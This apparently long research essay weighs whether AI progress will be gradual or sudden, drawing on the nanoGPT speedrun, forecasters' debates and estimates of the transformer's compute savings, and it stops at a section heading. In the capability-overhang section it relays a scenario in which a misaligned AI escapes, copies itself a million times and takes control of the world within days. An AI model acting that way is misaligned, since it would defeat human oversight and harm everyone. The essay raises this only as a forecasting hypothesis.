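METR also sorted the main contest's records by originality, with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5, but they appeared both early and late. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting parameters that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted, and contestants were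 still inventing new mechanisms around the sixtieth record.

Some of the early speed came from catching up with published research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. A field at the frontier has no such finished work to borrow, so the first 15-fold gain is weak evidence of how quickly new discoveries accumulate.

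The contest also leaves little room for a jump like the transformer, because everyone starts with a transformer, trains a small model and aims for a fixed target. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the records, found no changes whose benefit clearly grew strongly with the size of the model. The largest gains have come from changes whose benefit does grow that way, including the transformer itself. So while the speedrun is good evidence that many small changes can add up to a large one, it is poor evidence that larger changes have stopped.

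The same improvements carry over to some other work. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. Many of Karpathy's latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the roughly 600-fold saving, but the change is still very large, and nobody would trace it to a single breakthrough.

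### How much of the space people search

Yudkowsky mainly objected that a field can be full of people without many of them looking for new ideas. He thought few professionals were "trying all the things that will sound obvious in retrospect", and fewer still would pursue an approach that nobody had tried. Cotra understood him to mean that progress might be smooth if everyone were investigating the right lines of research, but that AGI would then have arrived much sooner.

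The speedrun gives him some support. According to METR, an AI research system called Station found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings. Human contestants had missed this for months, though the program was small and public and they were all trying to speed it up. Muon also came from a hobby-scale contest, and developers later used it in much larger models. But neither case involved a giant gain, and people can leave many ideas unexplored even if none of them is large. Muon was one of the invented ideas that together made training only 1.6 times faster, so its own contribution must have been well below Christiano's factor of four.

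Shah and colleagues supply a stronger argument for Yudkowsky while making a different point. They expect the current paradigm to last, partly because its success discourages research on alternatives. A new approach is riskier, takes longer to produce results, and might make expensive equipment and existing expertise less useful. They note that rising costs could push some developers to look for cheaper methods, but still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of investment. That makes a change of paradigm less likely in any given year. It also means that having thousands of researchers, which makes ordinary progress smooth, doesn't show that anyone has thoroughly explored the alternatives.

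A critic on LessWrong pointed out to Christiano that the answer then depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many more were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships. After any jump, somebody can say that the successful approach was its own uncrowded field. The critic also suggested that cause and effect might be reversed, with people crowding into problems that offer many small, profitable improvements. A crowd would then show that small improvements are available now, but it would not rule out a larger idea.

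Christiano answered that most new approaches are worse than the existing technology at first, and that in important areas people notice them and invest heavily well before they overtake it. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. An observer can then track the fairly smooth progress of both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

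This is a better defence than counting researchers, because it doesn't require anyone to have searched the whole space. But it only works if outsiders can see the new approach for some time while it is still inferior. Christiano acknowledged that a private project might put 20 person-years into an idea before announcing it, so outsiders would see a sudden jump even though the developers had seen steady improvement. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer.

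## Whether one missing idea would make the next jump the last

Christiano's defence depends on outsiders seeing a new approach while it is still weak. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, described how a new approach might have almost no weak stage. He asked which number in Yudkowsky's guess of zero to two more breakthroughs was right, because he thought zero and one would lead to very different worlds.

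### Enough ideas already, or one too few

In the first of Tyre's worlds, people have already found every idea they need for superintelligence, an AI that works things out far better and faster than humans in nearly every domain. Companies train transformers on internet text, then on tasks whose answers a program can check and on material written by smarter models. Today's models still lack some abilities, but they gain them through scaling, as they have gained others. Each new model can do harder jobs alone, progressing from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, a researcher, and eventually a once-in-a-generation researcher. Tyre thought AI might pass through the last of these stages within months or even weeks, but without skipping any. The work would also need enormous data centres, which governments could find and regulate.

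Dario Amodei holds something close to this view. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes a February podcast on which he revisited his 2017 hypothesis that ingenuity and new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training.

In Tyre's other world, language models lack something that scaling will not supply. They become superhuman in one domain after another, but never become scientists who come up with ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. AGI then requires at least one more technique. Tyre's example is continual learning, which would let an AI reorganise its concepts as it works. Someone replying to him compared current models to an employee who is always on the first day of the job, however good the notes from earlier days are.

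Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees the same gap. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he points out that companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves. He describes himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term.

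Tyre did not claim to know how many ideas are missing. If none are, AGI needs no further jump. If one is missing, the next jump of this kind is also the last. If two are missing, people get one more advance like the transformer that they can survive and perhaps learn from.

### How the overhang works

Tyre's argument for a sudden rise depends on what he calls a capability overhang, the strengths that models gain before someone finds the missing idea. Current models already have far more knowledge than any person, can process a long document all at once, and think much faster than people. Companies continue to improve all of these, so the later the missing idea is found, the larger the overhang will be.

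Then somebody thinks of the idea and tries it on a model that already has everything else. The result might be a weak example of its kind, as GPT-2 was among language models, but it would start with all the older strengths. Tyre thought it might already be the most capable being on the planet. If it did anything earlier models couldn't, its developers would be tempted to train it for longer or use the technique on a larger model. If its goals conflicted with ours, he expected it to escape, copy itself a million times and take control of the world within hours or days. It would quickly work out its situation because it would already know a great deal about the world.

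An invented example shows why there might be no warning. Suppose research ability is knowledge times speed times originality, and a typical scientist scores 1 on each. A model that scores 20 on knowledge, 50 on speed and 0 on originality can't do any research. If its successor scores 0.05 on originality and the same on the other two, its research ability is 20 × 50 × 0.05, or 50 times the scientist's. Before the successor is built, every test of original research gives a score of zero, and scores on knowledge and speed rise smoothly but contain no information about originality.

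But the strengths may not multiply. If the weakest ability sets the limit, the same successor has a twentieth of a scientist's research ability, and its developers can watch it improve over several versions. Multiplying is more plausible for mathematics and theory, where a fast thinker can try many ideas and discard the bad ones, than for research that has to wait for experiments or where judging an idea is as hard as having it. Tyre's argument holds only if the missing ability acts more like a factor multiplied with the others than like a limit on them.

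Regulation would also be harder in this world, because a government can count data centres but can't easily tell when a researcher has had the crucial insight.

### Byrnes's case for a small, sudden successor

Tyre's missing piece could be added to a language model, but Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, offers the human cortex as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. He describes the cortex as roughly 100 million copies of one repeating unit, all running more or less the same algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that one design have invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody has a theory of the cortex that works as a program, so he thinks a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" has yet to be found.

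He expects this kind of AI to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Based on his figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, that is at most 2 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of GPT-3's training compute. If he is right, tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and limits on giant data centres would help only slightly.

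Byrnes expects the rise to be sudden because most of the work would come before the new AI is useful for anything. Language models copy human text, which gives them impressive abilities early but, in his view, also keeps them near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to build its abilities from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Similarly, anything that could stop a brain-like AI from reaching superintelligence would probably have already stopped it from doing useful intellectual work.

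He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, where language models make the same progress, it takes millions of person-years. He guesses the change would happen within two years, and perhaps in no time at all if a single training run goes from one level to the other. This could happen without AI improving itself, and the developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent.

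Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also answers Christiano's argument that speed, scale and copying would make weaker AIs useful first. He says a slow rise needs a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

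### Greenblatt's reply

The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He suggested that the algorithm's inefficiency would be a bottleneck. Early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would train a weaker AI of the same kind on a huge cluster and use it to automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, so that progress from the new method would partly continue the existing trend.

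He didn't think a simple core implied a short path either. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but that getting them to their present level took many years of research. He also expected developers to add imitation of human data to a brain-like AI, even if the brain makes less use of it, because this would produce results sooner.

Greenblatt used the Go example against Byrnes. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and imitating human players helped them do it. By his estimate, AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player to well beyond the world's best would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AIs matching top human experts, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held, covering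 the same distance, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

Another commenter added that evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many improvements, perhaps 20, and an AI with only some of them would already have some value. The commenter allowed that one of the 20 might still supply most of the value. Someone else pointed out that engineers copying a finished design may work out the parts in a different order. A modern steam engine evolved from cruder engines that worked, but a copy may do nothing until the last part is installed.

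Byrnes replied that weak early versions are consistent with his view. His claim covers only what happens after the new AI first does something impressive that language models can't. Before that, it would do worse than products people already use, so few people would notice it. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison favours a slower scenario, in which language models first automate much human work and the new method then overtakes the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

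Byrnes has the stronger argument on one point. Christiano expected people to notice a new method and invest in it while it was still inferior, but good language models raise the standard it has to reach before anyone cares, so much of its early progress could go unnoticed. Byrnes's numbers have much weaker support. He introduces his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno, maybe", and his compute figure rests on his opinion of what the brain computes. In July 2026 he added a pointer to his later study of how language models became more efficient. He thinks their long series of improvements comes largely from their reliance on data and compute, and so would not apply to brain-like AI. Even if that is right, it removes only one reason to expect a slow rise.

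### The sceptics' version

Other critics of language models also expect AGI to need a new idea, but conclude that AGI is not close. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that further improvements to language models will bring steeply diminishing returns and drift away from what people mean by getting smarter. He thinks the models do best on tasks that resemble their training data, or where a person makes the output useful, and that they lose focus over long chains of reasoning. His recent examples were Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which are now weak evidence about how far the method can go because OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.

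Thane Ruthenis is an unusual sceptic because he takes little comfort in the delay. He expected that everyone would by default die less than a year after somebody found the right approach. In *A Bear Case* he says he doesn't know when somebody will find it, but he guesses the 2030s and calls this outlook "fairly optimistic". Byrnes's loose guess of 5 to 25 years from 2025 includes that decade.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects a longer path and is less afraid of where it leads. In July 2026 he told the RAISE conference that language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change and how actions will affect it. In October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about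 human extinction*). He expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, before it reaches ours (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, 2026).

LeCun's ladder of animals is an answer to Tyre, though he may not have meant it as one. A rat-level AI would be a clear warning. But the ladder assumes that the new system starts from scratch. If somebody connected a rat-level world model to a language model trained on most of the internet, the combination might not resemble any animal on the ladder.

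Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wants to combine neural networks with older, rule-based programming, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In October 2025, he wrote in *The last few months have been devastating* that AGI was "not imminent" and that language models were not the easy route to it. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 and said that neurosymbolic AI was starting to rise.

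In an interview published on November 7, 2026, he claimed that the change had already happened. He said AI companies had stopped relying on larger models alone in late 2023 and had begun surrounding them with conventional programs, without admitting it. Infobae gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code of more than 500,000 lines was accidentally made public in March. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

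A count of lines doesn't measure how much of the ability comes from the program and how much from the model. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone in such a loop got lost within ten steps. He also notes that the surrounding program handles permissions, tools and memory, while all knowledge of the subject still comes from the model. But if Marcus is right that this is the hybrid he has long asked for, the case for a long wait is weaker, because companies built it in under three years as an addition to language models, and gradually enough that he could accuse them of hiding it.

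The sceptics also need to show that the missing idea is hard to find, not just missing. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's central algorithm, so if language models stall, there is no reason to expect a replacement in the next five or ten years. Greenblatt replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the experiments. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, about as many as GPT-3's training used. That much compute cost around $200,000 when he wrote, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. He still gave AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if current progress fizzled out.

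### Would the new idea start weak?

A commenter in Tyre's thread asked why a new idea wouldn't first appear in a poor version that slightly improved on existing methods, with better versions following. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, and the commenter thought they had progressed very continuously. OpenAI had some kind of prototype by November 2023, long before it released o1, its first reasoning model. Companies also try new ideas on small models first, which smooths progress, although gaps between large training runs can make it jumpier.

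The commenter gave about a 10% chance that a large breakthrough, over about a month, would take AI from well below very powerful to very powerful. They gave about 40%, with a good deal of uncertainty, to a milder case in which very powerful AI arrives while a new method, less than a year old, has temporarily made progress substantially faster. If the two cases don't overlap, that leaves a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives without any recent shift of that size. So even someone who mostly expects gradual progress can think a late change of method is about as likely as not.

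Reasoning models are a fair test of Tyre's mechanism, because developers added a new technique to models that already had enormous knowledge and speed. The combination improved in stages. But this is only one case, and the technique was evidently not the last missing idea. Outsiders missed the early stages, so progress that was continuous for OpenAI's staff could surprise everybody else.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has a different reason to expect continuity. His *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) treats AI methods as a family tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer, which descends from deep learning and ultimately from the neural networks of the 1950s. AGI will probably share some of these ancestors. LeCun, for instance, wants to abandon language models but keep deep learning, while Marcus would add something from outside deep learning. Alexander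 estimates the wait for a new paradigm from how long ago the earlier breakthroughs happened, and concludes that even a major one could come soon.

He also expects the new paradigm to continue the existing trend. In the past, he argues, new methods mattered because they allowed scaling to continue after an old method stopped turning extra compute into better results. He expects that companies won't risk replacing language models while they still improve. If they stop improving, companies will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress will then continue from the same point at the same rate. Alexander therefore thinks that extrapolating from language models gives the best forecast even if they never become AGI. He extrapolates the same way in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will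 be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence.

Two parts of this argument are in tension. If companies ignore alternatives for as long as language models keep improving, nobody will test those alternatives at full size. When a company finally does, it may discover that the new method uses the available compute far better, and progress would then leap ahead of the old trend instead of rejoining it. One of Christiano's critics similarly argued that people invest little in a new technology while it is inferior, which leaves more room for rapid improvement when they switch to it. Alexander's forecast is most plausible if companies try alternatives often enough to switch as soon as one is slightly ahead.

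### Two readings of the GPT models

People who expect AI to advance gradually argue that GPT began as a weak prototype, GPT-1, which people scaled and refined in public for years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. They therefore expect the successor to language models to also have weak early versions, like GPT-1 and GPT-2, that people will have time to study.

Byrnes and Alexander both doubt that the successor would take as long. Byrnes points out that getting from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took five years, during which companies had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts. A new method would have both from the start. Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". He thinks that in 2030 any leading company willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a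 model the size of a human brain.

Another critic of Christiano took the transformer as evidence for a jump. Recurrent networks could not make good use of the compute that transformers later absorbed, and no small change turns a recurrent network into a transformer. If the transformer had been invented later, there would have been more unused compute to run it on. On this view, the rise of the GPT models was gradual partly because the transformer was invented before anyone had built the machines to exploit it.

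How fast a successor could improve therefore depends on how much of those five years went on buying compute and how much on learning to use the method. The compute is now in place, but people would still have to learn how to use a new method well. The gains in the nanoGPT speedrun came from dozens of separate improvements, many of them specific to that program. A new design would start without most of the equivalent improvements, although some general tools, such as Muon, might carry over. It would probably be weak at first, but perhaps only briefly, since thousands of engineers and AI coding agents could start looking for those improvements as soon as the method looked promising.

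## How large a jump the transformer was

On the day Christiano told Yudkowsky not to expect more wins as big as the transformer, he first guessed that even the transformer had probably been worth less than a fourfold increase in compute. He then looked up the figures in the paper that introduced it, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and they seemed to show gains of 10 to 100 times.

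### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a translation shares more words and short phrases with a human one. They also estimated the number of operations used to train each system. Some of the older systems are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models.

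| System | German score | Operations (German) | French score | Operations (French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent network | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
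| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer scored a point higher than the GNMT ensemble on German translation, and the ensemble took about 55 times as many operations to train. The transformer trained for 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds, on eight graphics processors that could each sustain about 9.5 trillion operations a second, for a total of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The ensemble took 1.8 × 10²⁰.

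Since the transformer also scored higher than the GNMT ensemble, it could have matched the ensemble with even less compute. The big transformer used seven times the compute of the base one and scored 1.1 points higher. If smaller transformers followed the same trend, one with about a sixth of the base model's compute would have matched the GNMT ensemble's score of 26.30, using about 320 times less compute than the ensemble. The same method gives about 120 times less compute than the ConvS2S ensemble and 57 times less than the mixture of experts, the best earlier single model.

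The French results are less impressive. The base transformer scored below every older system in the table, so only the big one can show a gain. Interpolating between the two transformers suggests that a transformer could match the ConvS2S ensemble's score with about 68 times less training compute, and the mixture of experts' score with about 10 times less.

Christiano put the gain at about 100 times for German and 10 times for French. He didn't show his working, but both numbers are close to results from this method. Yudkowsky suggested having somebody check the claim, since surprising statements in papers are wrong more often than unsurprising ones. A LessWrong commenter checked it and concluded that the table did not support a gain of 10 to 100 times very well. The commenter's estimates ranged from no gain to more than 300 times, depending on the calculation. Every method had obvious problems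 and produced a huge gap between French and German.

It is easy to reproduce the result that the transformer brought no gain. If we draw a line through the French scores of the single ConvS2S model and its ensemble, and extend it down to the base transformer's 38.1, it implies that ConvS2S could have reached that score with an eighth of the transformer's compute. This is hard to believe, because it extends the line to a model with several hundred times less compute than the single ConvS2S. But the figure of 320 also depends on extending a line, though over a much shorter distance.

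The size of the jump also depends on whether the transformer is compared with single models or with ensembles. Google's French ensemble used about eight times the compute of its single model and scored 1.2 points higher. If one larger model would have made better use of that compute, comparing the transformer with the ensemble exaggerates the transformer's advantage. The commenter wondered why ensembles were popular before transformers but not after. He or she said the conclusion would be much weaker if combining older models had worked better than enlarging them.

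The table has other weaknesses. It lists the big transformer's French score as 41.8, but the paper's text gives 41.0, which would put it behind both the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles. The compute estimates multiply training time by each processor's capacity, so they count idle time as computation. Some of the transformer's apparent reduction in compute may therefore come from keeping the processors busy, which is a real benefit, rather than from needing fewer operations.

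The lead looks much smaller in years. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) lists a German score of 20.7 for the system that won the 2014 competition on this task. The best score had risen to 26.36 by the time the transformer appeared in 2017, or about 1.9 points a year. The transformer added another two points, so it was roughly one year ahead of a straight-line trend, if the papers' scores are comparable. A one-year lead is compatible with a hundredfold saving in compute because extra compute improved older systems very little. Gaining two points by enlarging an ensemble would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

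### Recurrent networks at larger sizes

These translation models were tiny by later standards, and the GPT models mattered because they kept improving as they grew. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, trained on the same text with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones. One would expect this if details fade from a recurrent network's running summary.

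Another LessWrong commenter cited a graph from Kaplan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks stall beyond about 100 million parameters. The commenter doubted that anyone could train one the size of GPT-3, and thought it would cost far more if they could. Christiano replied that even if the graph was right, LSTMs had stalled at a scale too close to that of current work for their case to be a model for an abrupt takeoff.

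The size of the transformer's gain depends on whether LSTMs stop improving with scale or just improve more slowly. If they stop, no amount of compute lets them catch up, and the gain becomes infinite. In a later discussion, someone claimed that language models had no continuous scaling laws before the transformer. Another participant replied that a paper published about six months after the transformer's had found such laws for LSTMs, without mentioning transformers. So LSTMs did improve predictably with scale, at least over the range tested.

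A second comparison comes from speech recognition, where Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol fitted scaling laws to transformers and LSTMs in 2021. According to the commenter who cited the graph, transformers were about twice as efficient in the range tested, and their error also fell faster as compute grew. Error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.197 for transformers and −0.167 for LSTMs. The commenter extended these curves by a factor of 36,400, roughly the distance from the speech models to GPT-3, and got an advantage of only about six times for transformers.

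The commenter thought this understated the transformer's advantage because the speech task was too easy. The models had already reached an error of 0.32, close to the estimated minimum of 0.30, so no design could do much better. Language models like GPT-3 were still far from their minimum. This is a good reason not to apply the factor of six to text, but we can't work out the right factor from it.

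### If nobody had invented the transformer

The same commenter argued that without transformers, OpenAI would have built its GPT series from recurrent networks and spent $10 million on a third model that failed. The field would then have kept to models of under 100 million parameters, and other companies would not have built their very large imitations of GPT-3. The commenter compared this to aviation, where people in the 1950s extrapolated from centuries of rising speeds and expected personal rocket planes. The commenter thought this outcome was obvious, since no improved recurrent network had appeared to continue the trend.

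Christiano replied that nobody can see a counterfactual "by simply looking", because it depends on what researchers would have done instead. This is a fair reply because, once transformers worked, people had much less reason to spend years improving recurrent networks. We can therefore infer little from the lack of a better one about what they might have found.

Christiano also asked which invention was supposed to be missing, since researchers already combined attention with LSTMs. If the commenter meant a world where someone proposed attention in 2014 and nobody adopted it, Christiano might agree about the consequences, but he didn't find that world plausible. If attention was widely used, the commenter had to suppose that for years nobody thought of self-attention, in which the words of a passage attend to one another.

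The history supports his view. Luong and colleagues had already raised one recurrent translation model's German score from 14.0 to 16.8 by adding attention. That was a larger gain in points than the transformer's, though from a much lower starting score. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, cites earlier uses of self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation, and notes that in a few cases people had used attention without a recurrent network. The transformer was new in relying on self-attention for the whole task of turning one sequence into another.

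Other groups were also trying to remove the step-by-step processing that made recurrent networks slow to train. The Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S all replaced it with convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring words and can process every position at once. The number of operations needed to connect two distant words grows in proportion to the distance between them in ConvS2S and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, but stays constant in a transformer. A ConvS2S ensemble held the best scores in both languages before the transformer.

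The last step still took more than deleting the LSTM. A transformer runs several attention mechanisms, or heads, side by side, and Vaswani and colleagues scored 0.9 points lower on their German test when they used only one. Removing dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, lowered the score by 1.2 points. A group that had the main idea but handled the details poorly might have published an unimpressive result. With so many people working on similar ideas, that seems more likely to have caused a delay of a year or two than a long plateau, but there is no way to check.

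### The transformer's share of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the transformer's contribution in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected published results for 231 language models and fitted a formula relating each model's error to its size, training data and publication date. They then added a term that lowered every transformer's error by the same percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%.

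To convert that percentage into compute, they calculated how much smaller a transformer and its training data could be while still matching a model of another design. Their median estimate was a 7.2-fold saving in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They estimated that all improvements in training methods between 2014 and 2023 gave a saving of about 22,000-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, the transformer's share of the total is log 7.2 ÷ log 22,000, or about 20%.

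A LessWrong comment attributes to Epoch a figure of 23% for the period since the transformer's publication. The paper's calculated figure is 20% for the nine years from 2014. The figures are close, but the difference in period matters because a shorter period has less total progress to divide.

With efficiency doubling every 8 months, a 7.2-fold saving equals nearly two years of progress. The ends of the interval correspond to a little over one year and nearly four years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists this rate alongside two others that imply doubling times of 6 and 7.5 months. At those rates, the saving would equal slightly less time.

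The method probably misses part of the effect. It applies the same percentage to every transformer, so if their advantage grows with size, the estimate is an average over the models in the sample. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, and the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that longer passages would favour transformers. Ho and colleagues add that the transformer may also have helped by giving people a productive use for much larger budgets, which their figure does not include.

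They also looked for a change in the overall rate of progress. Efficiency improved noticeably faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but cutoffs in neighbouring years showed only slight differences, and they did not count this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. In the later LessWrong discussion, Thomas Kwa said a graph of language models' prediction error over time shows basically no jump when transformers arrive, only a possible change in slope that might come from a change in how people measured the error. He thought a similar innovation in future was about as likely to produce a jump as to change only the slope.

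### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs themselves. They built LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, trained them on web text, and recorded the lowest error each design could reach with a given amount of compute. Text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted an estimated minimum error of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest. If C is the number of operations, the avoidable error is

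- 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM
- 86.2 × C^−0.093 for a modern transformer.

Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of the transformer's. At equal error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as roughly the 0.28th power of the LSTM's compute, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase. On these curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations uses about 7 times as much compute as a transformer of equal quality. The ratio is about 26 at 10¹⁸ operations and about 94 at 10²⁰.

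Gundlach and colleagues report savings of 7.9 and 29 times at two levels of performance, and about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. The modern transformer they tested includes several later improvements, such as better ways of representing word order. Reversing four of them barely changed the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089, so nearly all of the difference in slope comes from the switch to a transformer. They compare the 77 with an estimate of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. The Epoch estimate is 7.2, though Ho and colleagues also cite an older result of 61 for French translation, from a comparison with a 2014 recurrent system.

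They extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large budget in 2023, and estimate that the switch from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and data, which researchers adopted after 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. On the logarithmic measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, compared with Epoch's figure of 20%.

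The 72% figure is very uncertain, because all the models in the experiment were smaller than GPT-1 and 2023 compute budgets were thousands of times larger than any the experiment used. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the transformer's lead, and they left out later variants of the LSTM. But they used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage.

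*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the experiments cover only six of more than 40 innovations. It lists many used in recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and estimates that one of them, Muon, gives about a twofold gain. If the missing innovations add up to a large gain, the transformer's share must be smaller. But several of them came after 2023, where the study stops, so they matter more for progress since then than for the 72%. The measured slope of the LSTM curve doesn't depend on them.

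Because of this slope, the same invention can look modest at a small scale and enormous at a large one. Someone comparing the two designs with very little compute would have found little reason to switch. The fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be better, though that is also outside the tested range. The transformer's advantage grows as people train bigger models, even if nobody improves its design.

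This affects how to read the steady trend in efficiency since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so they show no yearly progress. Steady measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from one old idea that helps more as training compute grows, rather than from a supply of new ideas.

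This partly supports Christiano's view. If the gain grows with compute, and compute grows fairly steadily, even a very important idea improves the best models gradually. The 352-fold improvement did not arrive all at once in 2017. But he underestimated the size of the gain, which was well above a factor of four on most of these estimates, even at the compute budgets of the time.

The pattern also fits Yudkowsky's account of big wins that start small. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is less smooth than exponential trends make it look, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They also warn that an algorithm could perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers usually test ideas on small models, so they would reject it.

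The jump was also smooth because the transformer arrived before large training budgets did. If people had discovered it in 2023, the same idea could have produced a much sharper jump, from a 7-fold saving to a several-hundred-fold saving in the time it takes to train a few increasingly large models.

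## Whether the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke the trend

Researchers estimated the transformer's compute savings by comparing how much training each design needed to reach a given prediction error. But few of the people GPT-3 impressed had looked at its prediction error; they had seen it write a news story or pick up a new task from a handful of examples. A model's abilities could appear suddenly even while its error fell smoothly, and in late 2021 LessWrong commenters on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about whether this had happened.

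### The perplexity trend

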